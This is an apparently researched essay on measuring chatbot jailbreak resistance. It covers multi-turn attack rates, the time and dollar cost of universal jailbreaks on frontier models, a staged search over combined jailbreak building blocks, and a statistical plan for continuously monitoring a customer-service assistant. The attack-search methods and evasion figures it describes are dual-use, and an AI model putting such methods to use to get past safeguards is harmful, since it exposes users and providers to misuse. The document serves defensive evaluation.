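Single-turn rates alone can mislead a buyer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar single-turn rates, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was more than twice as high. Gemini 3 Pro had a far lower single-turn rate than Nova Lite but a far higher multi-turn rate. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and the multi-turn rate was the lower one for three of those eight.

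The Nova results suggest that the single-turn and multi-turn tests differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker with several turns could always open with the best single prompt, so extra turns can't make a competent attacker less successful. If multi-turn attacks do worse, they must be weaker or aim at harder requests. The gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates therefore doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone.

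The multi-turn rates are also less precise than the number of attacks implies, because each conversation contains nearly five attacks on average. For the 466 attacks on GPT-5.4, the margin of error would be about four points either way if all the attacks were independent, and nearly nine if attacks in the same conversation always had the same result. Even a nine-point margin couldn't explain a rise from 2.7% to 24.7%.

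Conley and Chang used success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process without rechecking them, so judge errors may affect both rates. They also tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product might have. Their results support testing both kinds of attack but don't provide a bypass rate for any product.

A multi-turn test with an attacker that writes new prompts should stay useful longer than a list of stored prompts, but it still becomes outdated if the attacker keeps using the same strategies. Its result also depends on when the attacker stops, since a person with a week to work on a system will probably achieve more than one who gives up after five turns.

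### Why measure effort?

Some evaluators therefore measure how much time or money a bypass takes. This works best for determined attackers, because a bypass rate may not distinguish between systems that they can all eventually defeat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes stress tests in which the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of harmful requests) for every system they tested.

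The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert tried to get each to answer requests related to biological misuse. The expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known bypass on the earlier system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

The two finished jailbreaks worked about equally well, so a tester who reported only their success rates would have seen almost no difference between the systems, although the later one was much harder to break. Measuring effort shows that difference and lets a developer compare the effort an attack takes with what a likely attacker would be willing to put in. Seven hours of expert work might deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

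Measuring effort would also directly test Vassilev's argument that continuous work makes attacks harder. If a patch blocks 50 known prompts but an expert still needs only ten minutes to find another bypass, the patch has achieved little.

The institute's other results show that one effort figure can't describe a whole system. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so a buyer can't assume a more capable model will take more effort to break.

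The Decoder reports that the institute later developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. This doesn't show that progress had stopped after the earlier seven-hour result, because that test concerned biology.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures in dollars how much effort a bypass takes. Timm and colleagues tested whether four leading models would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 combinations of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

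To save money, they tested each combination in three stages for each model and subject:

1. They tried it on eight harmful requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried it on 24 different requests and again required success on at least half.
3. They ran it on all 72 requests for that subject. If it worked on at least 75%, they called it a universal jailbreak.

The table shows the number of universal jailbreaks found and two estimates of the cost. The last column gives the range across subjects, excluding biology for Grok and Gemini because the random search found no universal jailbreak there.

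| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert choices | Average cost per jailbreak | Expected cost of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken at an average cost of under $300 per universal jailbreak. FAR.AI used this average in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), dividing the total spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 imply a total of about $3,700.

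A real attacker would stop after finding one that worked. The expected cost of the first one is roughly

$$\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per combination}\times\text{combinations tried}$$

Suppose each attempt costs five cents. The attacker screens every combination on eight requests, then tests the promising ones, a tenth of the total, on 95 more, for 103 in all. That averages 17.5 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is a universal jailbreak, the attacker expects to make 875 attempts and spend about $44 to find one. The full formula gives a higher estimate if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

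The results depend on how cost is defined. By expected cost, Gemini's cheapest subject is $307, so it no longer falls below $300. Cybersecurity was Grok's cheapest subject by average cost, at $24, but by expected cost it was the most expensive of the four subjects where Grok's guardrails were broken, at $206. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every subject, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

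The models' ranking is more dependable than the cost figures. When Timm and colleagues varied the number of screening requests from zero to 30, Gemini's median cost across subjects ranged from $285 to $3,300 and Grok's from $122 to $925. Grok was always cheaper to break than Gemini, and the other two models always had the highest lower bounds.

Judging errors probably made successful attacks look rarer than they were. Three automated checks had to agree before a reply counted as a success. Compared with human labels, this method missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of other replies as successes. If those rates applied evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and fall short of the 75% standard. These errors leave more doubt about the two models that seemed to resist the attacks than about the two that were easy to break.

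### The $14,000 bound

The lower bound for the two models where no universal jailbreak was found uses the zero-failure calculation from certification and converts the result into a cost. By the rule of three, finding none among 1,000 random combinations suggests that at most about three in 1,000 would work. Multiplying the number of combinations an attacker would have to try at that rate by the cost of testing each one gives a minimum cost for the search.

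Like the 720 clean runs of Claude Code, the bound doesn't cover attackers who search differently. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the target's replies, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. The test therefore left out the attacks most likely to succeed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is "not a certificate of safety", according to the announcement.

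The estimated cost of finding a jailbreak can depend heavily on the search method. Timm and colleagues tried the same 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any subject. The UK institute's experts had found one for cybersecurity in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of labour, far below the $14,000 that the leaderboard's method suggests for a model with no failures. OpenAI had updated its safeguards after the institute's test, which may explain some of the difference.

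### What an effort figure leaves out

The leaderboard's prices cover the model's charges for each attempt but not the labour of building the toolkit, which Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay more, while a more skilled one could pay much less. Of the combinations the expert chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for random combinations. For Gemini, the expert's rate was 46%, about 26 times the random rate of 1.8%.

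The estimated price of a jailbreak can also change for reasons unrelated to the guardrails. If a provider halved its charges, the estimate would halve too. Measuring effort in hours of expert time avoids this problem, but the hours vary with the expert. The UK institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own staff.

Time measurements need repetition, just as bypass rates do. The 40-fold difference comes from one reported search on each of two systems, and luck greatly affects how long a search takes. If an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, a single seven-hour search is compatible with an average of about two to 280 hours, at 95% confidence. Under the same assumption, the true ratio between the two systems' average times could be barely above one or more than 1,000. The result is reasonable evidence that the later system was harder to break,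 but weak evidence that it was 40 times harder.

Several experts working separately would give a better estimate. The tester should also report the searches that failed. If four of ten experts find a jailbreak within eight hours, averaging only their four times would make the system look easier to break than it is. A curve showing the share of experts who had succeeded after each hour would use all ten results, much as a best-of-k curve shows the share of requests that have succeeded after each try.

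### Why effort figures go out of date

The expert got the ten-minute result with a bypass that was already public, while the seven-hour result required a new one. The comparison therefore mixes the strength of the two systems with how much people had already published about attacking them. If the expert had posted the seven-hour jailbreak online, the next attacker might have needed only ten minutes to use it, even though the system hadn't changed.

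Publishing a bypass can therefore quickly reduce the effort an attacker needs, and a good patch can raise it again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Without one, a known weakness may stay unpatched longer, and an effort estimate made before its discovery will overstate the work an attacker has to do.

New model versions also change the effort a bypass takes unevenly across subjects. Expert choices produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects the newer model had at least as many as the older one. An old figure could therefore be too low for one subject and too high for another.

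A certificate could state the minimum effort a bypass takes instead of promising that nobody can bypass the guardrails, but it would still need a date, a description of the attackers and a rule for renewal. Even a quick retest can fail to produce a current figure. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem prevented the UK institute from checking how well the final version worked.

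## What a continuous evaluation pipeline involves

In a continuous evaluation pipeline, a team measures the bypass rate, compares it with earlier results, repairs whatever has got worse, and routinely retests after each repair.

Suppose a broadband company runs a customer-service assistant on another company's model through an API. The assistant answers questions about bills, looks up the account of the customer it is talking to, and can refund up to $50. One filter checks each message and another checks each reply.

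### The policy, the attacker and the rate

The company first writes down what the assistant must never do: reveal another customer's details, issue a refund the company's rules forbid, or write a message that would help someone defraud a customer. A rule such as "be responsible" would be useless for testing, because two people could disagree about whether the same reply was a bypass.

The company then assumes an attacker with an ordinary customer account, no inside knowledge and one afternoon to try. The service locks an account after ten suspicious messages, so the company estimates the best-of-10 rate as well as the one-shot rate. The one-shot rate was 2% in early tests, and the company wants to notice if it doubles.

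More dangerous systems need a better-justified limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the harm a developer is willing to risk. Red-teamers record how many harmful requests they get answered and how much time they spend evading the safeguards. A model calculates the expected harm per year from these results and from experts' estimates of how many people would attempt the harm and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but it gives a reason for choosing one limit over another.

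### Two sets of attacks and one of ordinary requests

The company writes 600 adversarial prompts, 200 for each rule, and leaves them unchanged so that it can compare one week with the next. Each month it also assembles 200 new prompts based on recent attacks. It reports the two results separately. If the new prompts get harder every month, their bypass rate can rise even if the guardrails haven't weakened. Running the new prompts on the old version as well, if the provider still offers it, would show whether they have.

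Google has described how it finds new attacks on Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources: human red teams, automated red teams, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, classify it and assign someone to deal with it. Software then generates variants of it.

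Automated attackers can outperform human testers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. In a prompt injection test against GPT-5.1, this model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI does not share the model, so the broadband company would have to use weaker tools or hire testers.

The third set contains 1,000 legitimate requests from real customers, with personal details removed. It should include some that sound suspicious, such as a question about why a stranger's name is on the customer's bill.

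In *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), the software company Red Hat compared two filters on a mix of attacks and legitimate prompts. A filter that matched text patterns blocked 17% of the attacks, and a small classifier blocked 82%. Both let about 97% of the legitimate prompts through. The runs took roughly one minute and three minutes on a laptop, so a team could repeat the test after every edit to a filter.

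### Recording the set-up and running the trials

With every run, the company stores the model version, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the tools, the sampling and reasoning settings, the date given to the model, and the version of the judge and its instructions. It also keeps the full replies so that a new judge can score them later. If the bypass rate changes, someone can compare the records from before and after the change to look for a cause.

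The tests go through the whole system, in a copy of the service with invented customers. Two of the rules are then easy to check because software can search each reply for the invented customers' addresses and the copy's accounts for forbidden refunds, but the fraud rule needs a judge.

Each week the company sends each of the 600 fixed prompts and 1,000 legitimate requests once. Each month it also sends 200 of the fixed prompts ten times each to estimate the best-of-10 rate. Account locks would keep interrupting these tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving bans off, telling red-teamers when the system would have banned them, and adding the time it would take to get a new account. A separate team measures how long that takes.

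Testing a system with and without each layer shows how much that layer contributes. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* does this for a company chatbot, using 215 test conversations and NVIDIA's own filters.

| Set-up | Policy violations detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 75.0% | 0.91 seconds |
| With content filters | 83.0% | 1.29 seconds |
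| With jailbreak detection added | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds |
| With topic control added | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds |

The last two layers added little delay. With only 215 conversations, a figure such as 89.1% has a margin of error of about four points, so the broadband company would need a larger test to track small changes.

### Checking the judge

NVIDIA recommends running the judge several times on the same replies and having people label those where its verdict varies, along with a sample for each policy. The broadband company has people read every reply that the judge flags under the fraud rule, plus 300 random replies a month that it doesn't flag.

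Suppose the 300 contain no bypasses. By the rule of three, up to 1% of unflagged replies could still be bypasses. If confirmed bypasses make up 2% of all replies, the judge could be missing up to a third of the true total. To estimate the judge's miss rate better, the company also keeps 200 replies that people have labelled as bypasses and has each new version of the judge score them. It can then correct the measured bypass rate with the judge-error formula.

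Extra money may be better spent on more questions than on a better judge. In Kaplan's drift experiments, most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better judge would.

### Comparing with the baseline

The company wants to notice a rise from 2% to 4%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of independent trials it needs in each period is about

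$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

With the 5% false alarm rate and 80% chance of detection from Kaplan's calculation, the formula gives about 1,140 trials before and 1,140 after.

The fixed set contains only 600 prompts, but they are the same in every run, so the company can compare the assistant's responses to each prompt across runs. This removes much of the noise that comes from some prompts being harder to resist than others. For example, the company could rewrite the system prompt to make the assistant friendlier and run the fixed set on both versions.

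| | Bypass with new version | No bypass with new version |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass with old version | 9 | 3 |
| No bypass with old version | 15 | 573 |

The rate has risen from 12 in 600 (2%) to 24 in 600 (4%). Only the 18 prompts whose result changed are evidence of whether the two versions differ in safety. If the versions were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 15 to 3, in either direction, would happen only 0.8% of the time. Comparing only the totals, 12 and 24, as if the runs were unrelated would give a probability of about 4%.

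If $d$ is the share of prompts whose result changes and $\Delta$ is the change in the rate, the number of prompts needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $d$ is 3% and $\Delta$ is 2%, which gives about 580 prompts, half the earlier number. This reduction disappears if a prompt's result in one period is independent of its result in the next.

These calculations rely on correct standard errors. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If standard errors were half their true size, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 33%.

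### Fifty-two looks a year

Even with correct standard errors, the company will probably get false alarms if it tests every week. Fifty-two independent tests at the 5% level have a $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%, chance of producing at least one in a year. About half of the false alarms would wrongly show an improvement, which does less harm, but the chance of at least one that wrongly shows a worsening is still 73%.

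One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each has a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. The company would then need about 2,490 independent trials in each period to keep an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. It could instead rerun the test after every alarm and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. That would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm from 93% to about 12%, but it would also cut the chance of detecting a real rise from 80% to 64%.

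Factories handle the same problem with control charts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes three that suit AI systems. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single result falls outside set limits. A CUSUM chart adds up deviations from the target over time. An EWMA chart tracks a weighted average in which recent results count most.

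With 600 trials a week and a 2% bypass rate, the broadband company expects 12 bypasses a week, with a standard error of 3.4. A Shewhart chart with its limit set three standard errors above 12 raises an alarm at 23 or more bypasses. An unchanged system would reach that limit about once in seven years. But if the true rate rose to 3%, the alarm would take about seven weeks on average to go off, because the chart compares each week's count with the limit separately.

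A CUSUM chart can notice sooner. If $x_t$ is the number of bypasses in week $t$, the company keeps a running total:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-15)$$

The 15 is halfway between the 12 bypasses expected at 2% and the 18 expected at 3%. The company sets the alarm at a total of 12.

| Week | Bypasses | Bypasses minus 15 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | +4 | 6 |
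| 4 | 16 | +1 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | +5 | 12 (alarm) |

No single week came near 23, but four slightly bad weeks in a row were enough to trigger an alarm. On average, this chart would detect a rise to 3% in about five weeks and raise a false alarm less than once in ten years.

Both calculations treat the weekly results as independent trials with the same chance of a bypass. Results from a fixed set of prompts usually vary less than that, because some prompts nearly always fail and others nearly always succeed. The company can run a null test to measure how much its own results vary, then adjust the limits.

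### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Some newer tests, called anytime-valid tests, keep the chance of ever raising one below 5%, even if someone checks the result after every trial.

The easiest way to understand them is as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the bypass rate is 2% or lower. Each bypass doubles the gambler's money, and each clean trial multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%. If the rate is exactly 2%, the bet is fair:

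$$0.02\times 2 + 0.98\times\frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1$$

A gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So if the company raises an alarm when the money reaches $20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. With 8 bypasses in the first 200 trials, the gambler would have $4.90. With 16 in 400, the money would reach about $24, and the company would have good evidence that the rate is above 2%.

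*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduces a test of this kind. It sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, scores both replies and bets that the scores differ. A small neural network uses the earlier results to choose each bet. The user can set a tolerance so that small changes don't raise an alarm.

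They tried the test on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them to remove their safety training. Using up to 2,000 replies, the test detected almost 80% of the mildest changes to Llama 3, and it needed fewer replies to detect larger changes. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The scores measured toxic language, so the experiment doesn't show how many prompts the test would need to detect a change in a low bypass rate.

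This flexibility makes a test less likely to detect a real effect. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives an example with 100 observations, in which a classic sequential test detects a real effect 79% of the time. An ordinary test, which allows the results to be checked only once, after all 100 observations, detects it 91% of the time.

For a system that runs for years, the gambler's past losses are a bigger problem. If the bypass rate stays at 2% for ten weeks of 600 trials, the gambler will lose almost everything. If the rate then rises to 4%, the gambler would need nearly nine more weeks to reach $20, whereas a new gambler starting with $1 would typically need less than a week. The CUSUM chart avoids this because its total never falls below zero, but for the same reason it can't guarantee that the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% forever. The broadband company could reasonably use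 a new bet to judge each update and a CUSUM chart to watch for changes between updates.

Sequential tests can also save human labour. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a developer who needs to know whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. People label replies one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive, while an AI judge helps to choose which replies to label. However, the paper cites a 2025 result that correcting for the judge's errors can't cut the number of human labels by more than half unless the judge is more accurate than the model under test.

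### Acting on an alarm

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses to an alarm: recalibrating the system, falling back to a safer mode, conducting an audit, requesting human review, and suspending a feature. The broadband company first checks whether the judge or the test set has changed. Neither has, and the records show that only the system prompt differs.

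Of the 15 prompts that newly succeeded, 12 obtained forbidden refunds. If the friendlier prompt is still in testing, the company doesn't release it. If customers are already using it, the company restores the old prompt the same day and requires staff to approve refunds until it has rerun the test. Rolling back is usually the fastest option when the company made the change itself, but it may be impossible if the provider made the change and has withdrawn the old model.

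Patching takes longer, though some patches are quick. Gavish explains that Google can use simple configuration updates to change rules, such as which tools may follow one another, without waiting to retrain a model. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. If it predicts that the risk will exceed its limit, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

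The company then tests the repaired version on all three sets. Suppose a new system prompt brings bypasses on the fixed set back to 13 in 600, but false refusals rise from 10 to 40 in 1,000 because the assistant now turns down legitimate refund requests. If the legitimate set resembles ordinary traffic, the assistant would wrongly refuse about 6,000 more customers a month, out of 200,000 conversations. The company rewrites the prompt and tests again.

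When it accepts a version, the company has to decide whether to adopt the latest rate as its new baseline. Doing so every time could hide a gradual rise. If the rate rose by 0.3 points a month, no monthly comparison would look alarming, but after seven months the rate would have more than doubled, from 2% to 4.1%. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) proves a related result for groups of AI agents: a chart whose baseline adapts to legitimate change can miss an adversary who changes slowly enough. The company therefore also compares each version with the first one it approved.

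### When to run the tests

Practitioners haven't agreed on how often to test, as Rao and colleagues found. For the broadband company, a reasonable plan combines a schedule with triggers:

| When | What the company runs |
|---|---|
| Every week | The fixed set and the legitimate requests, once each |
| Every month | The ten-try test, the new attacks and the human check of the judge |
| Before any change to the model, prompts, filters, tools or settings goes live | The fixed set and the legitimate requests, on the old and new versions |
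| Within a day of learning about a new attack | That attack and several variants |

OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser illustrates the last trigger. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an automated attacker found a new class of attacks on the browser's agent. OpenAI retrained the agent against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update to all users. OpenAI can also imitate attacks it observes in real use and add them to the same process.

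The right interval depends mainly on how quickly a bypass leads to harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard on an assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. Because causing such harm takes a long time, the risk didn't exceed the limit until three months later, so responding within a month was fast enough. They chose their inputs for illustration and warn that a month would be too slow for harms that take only days.

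A forbidden refund takes seconds, but a fault that appears at a random time between weekly tests will be active for three and a half days on average before the next test begins. The $50 cap on refunds limits the damage in the meantime better than a daily test would.

### What live traffic adds

The company also has records of 200,000 real conversations a month. They show what customers ask, including attacks that nobody thought to put in a test set, and they are a good source for finding false refusals. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a new set of filters refused 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly refused. To look for bypasses, however, Anthropic relied on 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

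Live traffic alone can't give a bypass rate, because nobody knows how many bypasses went unnoticed or how many attempts people made. Suppose the company's filters blocked 1,900 attacks last month, and complaints revealed ten bypasses. Those records are compatible with a rate of 0.5% (10 out of 1,910) if there were no other attempts. They are also compatible with 9.5% (200 out of 2,100) if another 190 bypasses went unnoticed, or 2.8% (200 out of 7,100) if, on top of those 190, the model refused 5,000 attacks that no filter flagged.

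Trends in flagged traffic are ambiguous too. A rise in blocked attacks may mean that there are more attacks or that the filter has become better at recognising them, while a fall may mean that attackers have given up or found a way past the filter.

Random audits can fill part of the gap. Each month the company has people read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations that no filter flagged. If they find no bypasses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the share of unflagged conversations with a bypass, or about 600 conversations a month. After a year of audits that find none, the limit would fall to about 50 a month, provided the true share stayed the same.

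Reading the most suspicious conversations first finds more bypasses per hour. If a model picks out the 2,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations, and people read 500 of them and find ten bypasses, that suggests the group contains about 40. But if they spend the other half of their time reading 500 of the remaining 198,000 and find nothing, those 198,000 could still contain nearly 1,200 bypasses. The company needs to read some conversations chosen purely at random, because otherwise it will never find the kinds of attack that its model doesn't rate as suspicious.

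The auditors should also count the failed attacks they come across. Combining these with the attacks that the filters blocked gives a rough estimate of how many attempts people made, and so of the bypass rate in real use. The estimate will have a wide margin of error when attacks are rare. Reading customers' conversations intrudes on their privacy, so the company should remove names and addresses first and limit who can take part in the audit.

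Software can check for changes between audits. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) points out that a filter can become less accurate without anyone noticing, because labels rarely arrive in real time. Leong's monitor compares a filter's last 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample. In tests on four filters and five kinds of change, it detected 87% of the changes. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

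These changes were fairly easy to detect because most of the altered streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor. An alarm is a good reason to read a sample of recent conversations, but it could mean only that customers are asking about something new.

### How OpenAI and Google run theirs

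The most detailed public account of repeated outside testing is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again.

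The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained classifiers. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. OpenAI gives no bypass rates from before and after these changes, so its account doesn't show how far the rate fell.

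The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent separately. It found two software vulnerabilities and combined them with an attack on the agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Google tests its defences by simulating attacks on several of its office products, using the same set of test files each time. It runs every test with and without the defence it wants to measure. Gavish also says that Google divides its generated attacks into separate sets for training and validation. Google does not publish how often it runs the tests or how much they cost.

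### What it costs

OpenAI doesn't publish a cost either, but it mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing for its biological safeguards, over three campaigns. At an assumed $200 an hour, that testing would cost more than $1 million. Most companies can't spend that much, so critics can fairly argue that continuous evaluation suits only the largest developers.

The broadband company's plan is much cheaper. At five cents a trial, its weekly and monthly tests cost about $5,500 a year. Labelling and audits take about 45 hours a month, or $21,600 a year at $40 an hour. Hiring an expert red-teamer for one week each quarter at $200 an hour would add $32,000 a year. The total would then be about $59,000, roughly nine-tenths of it for people's time.

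The automated tests are therefore the last thing to cut. A smaller company could instead audit fewer conversations and replace the red-teamer with a bounty, which pays outsiders only when they find a bypass. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AISI's summary of its work with Clymer and colleagues, describes a bounty programme as one way to get a continuous signal of risk. Anthropic ran one for an earlier version of its classifiers, and participants found one universal jailbreak. A bounty with no successful claims is weak evidence of safety if the reward is too small to attract skilled people.

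The model provider could also do some of the testing. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, and it would be wasteful for each to search separately for jailbreaks that work on all of their products. Each business would still have to test its own prompts, tools and filters.

### Tuning to the test

A developer who sees the same 600 prompts every week will be tempted to fix only those and leave the guardrails open to close variants. The company can check for this by comparing the bypass rate on the fixed set with the rate on fresh variants of the same attacks. If the two rates diverge, it should stop using the fixed set to measure protection, though it can still use the set to check whether an update has undone an old fix.

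The problem also arises with automated attackers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of one kind of attack. OpenAI kept the test scenarios out of training and checked that the model hadn't simply started refusing more requests, but the model had still trained against the same attacker. In the scenarios that Trajectory Labs wrote for Anthropic, the same model failed in 19.03% of attempts with full access. The two tests used different kinds of prompt injection, so they don't measure how much of the gap comes from training against GPT-Red, but they show why a developer should also test with attackers it didn't use in training.

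Clymer and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the developer trains on its red team's prompts only through the same patching process that real attackers face. In their proposal, red-teamers earn large sums for successful attacks and own no shares in the company, so they have little reason to go easy on it.

### Relying on the provider's own reports

The broadband company depends on the provider to announce changes to the model, and a regulator would depend on the broadband company to report its weekly results. The provider or the broadband company could leave out bad news or choose a test likely to give good results.

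Outsiders can check some of this without the provider's permission. Richter and colleagues designed their test for cases such as a regulator that has certified a model and can access it only through an API. The regulator stores the certified version's replies, sends the same prompts to the current version and checks whether the replies differ. It should use ordinary accounts for at least some of the tests, since a provider could treat a known tester differently.

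Other checks need the provider's cooperation. The UK institute worked faster because OpenAI gave it versions of the models with some guardrails removed, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off account bans. OpenAI granted this access voluntarily, and the account of the results comes from OpenAI itself. A contract or a law could require such access and let the testers publish their findings without the provider's approval.
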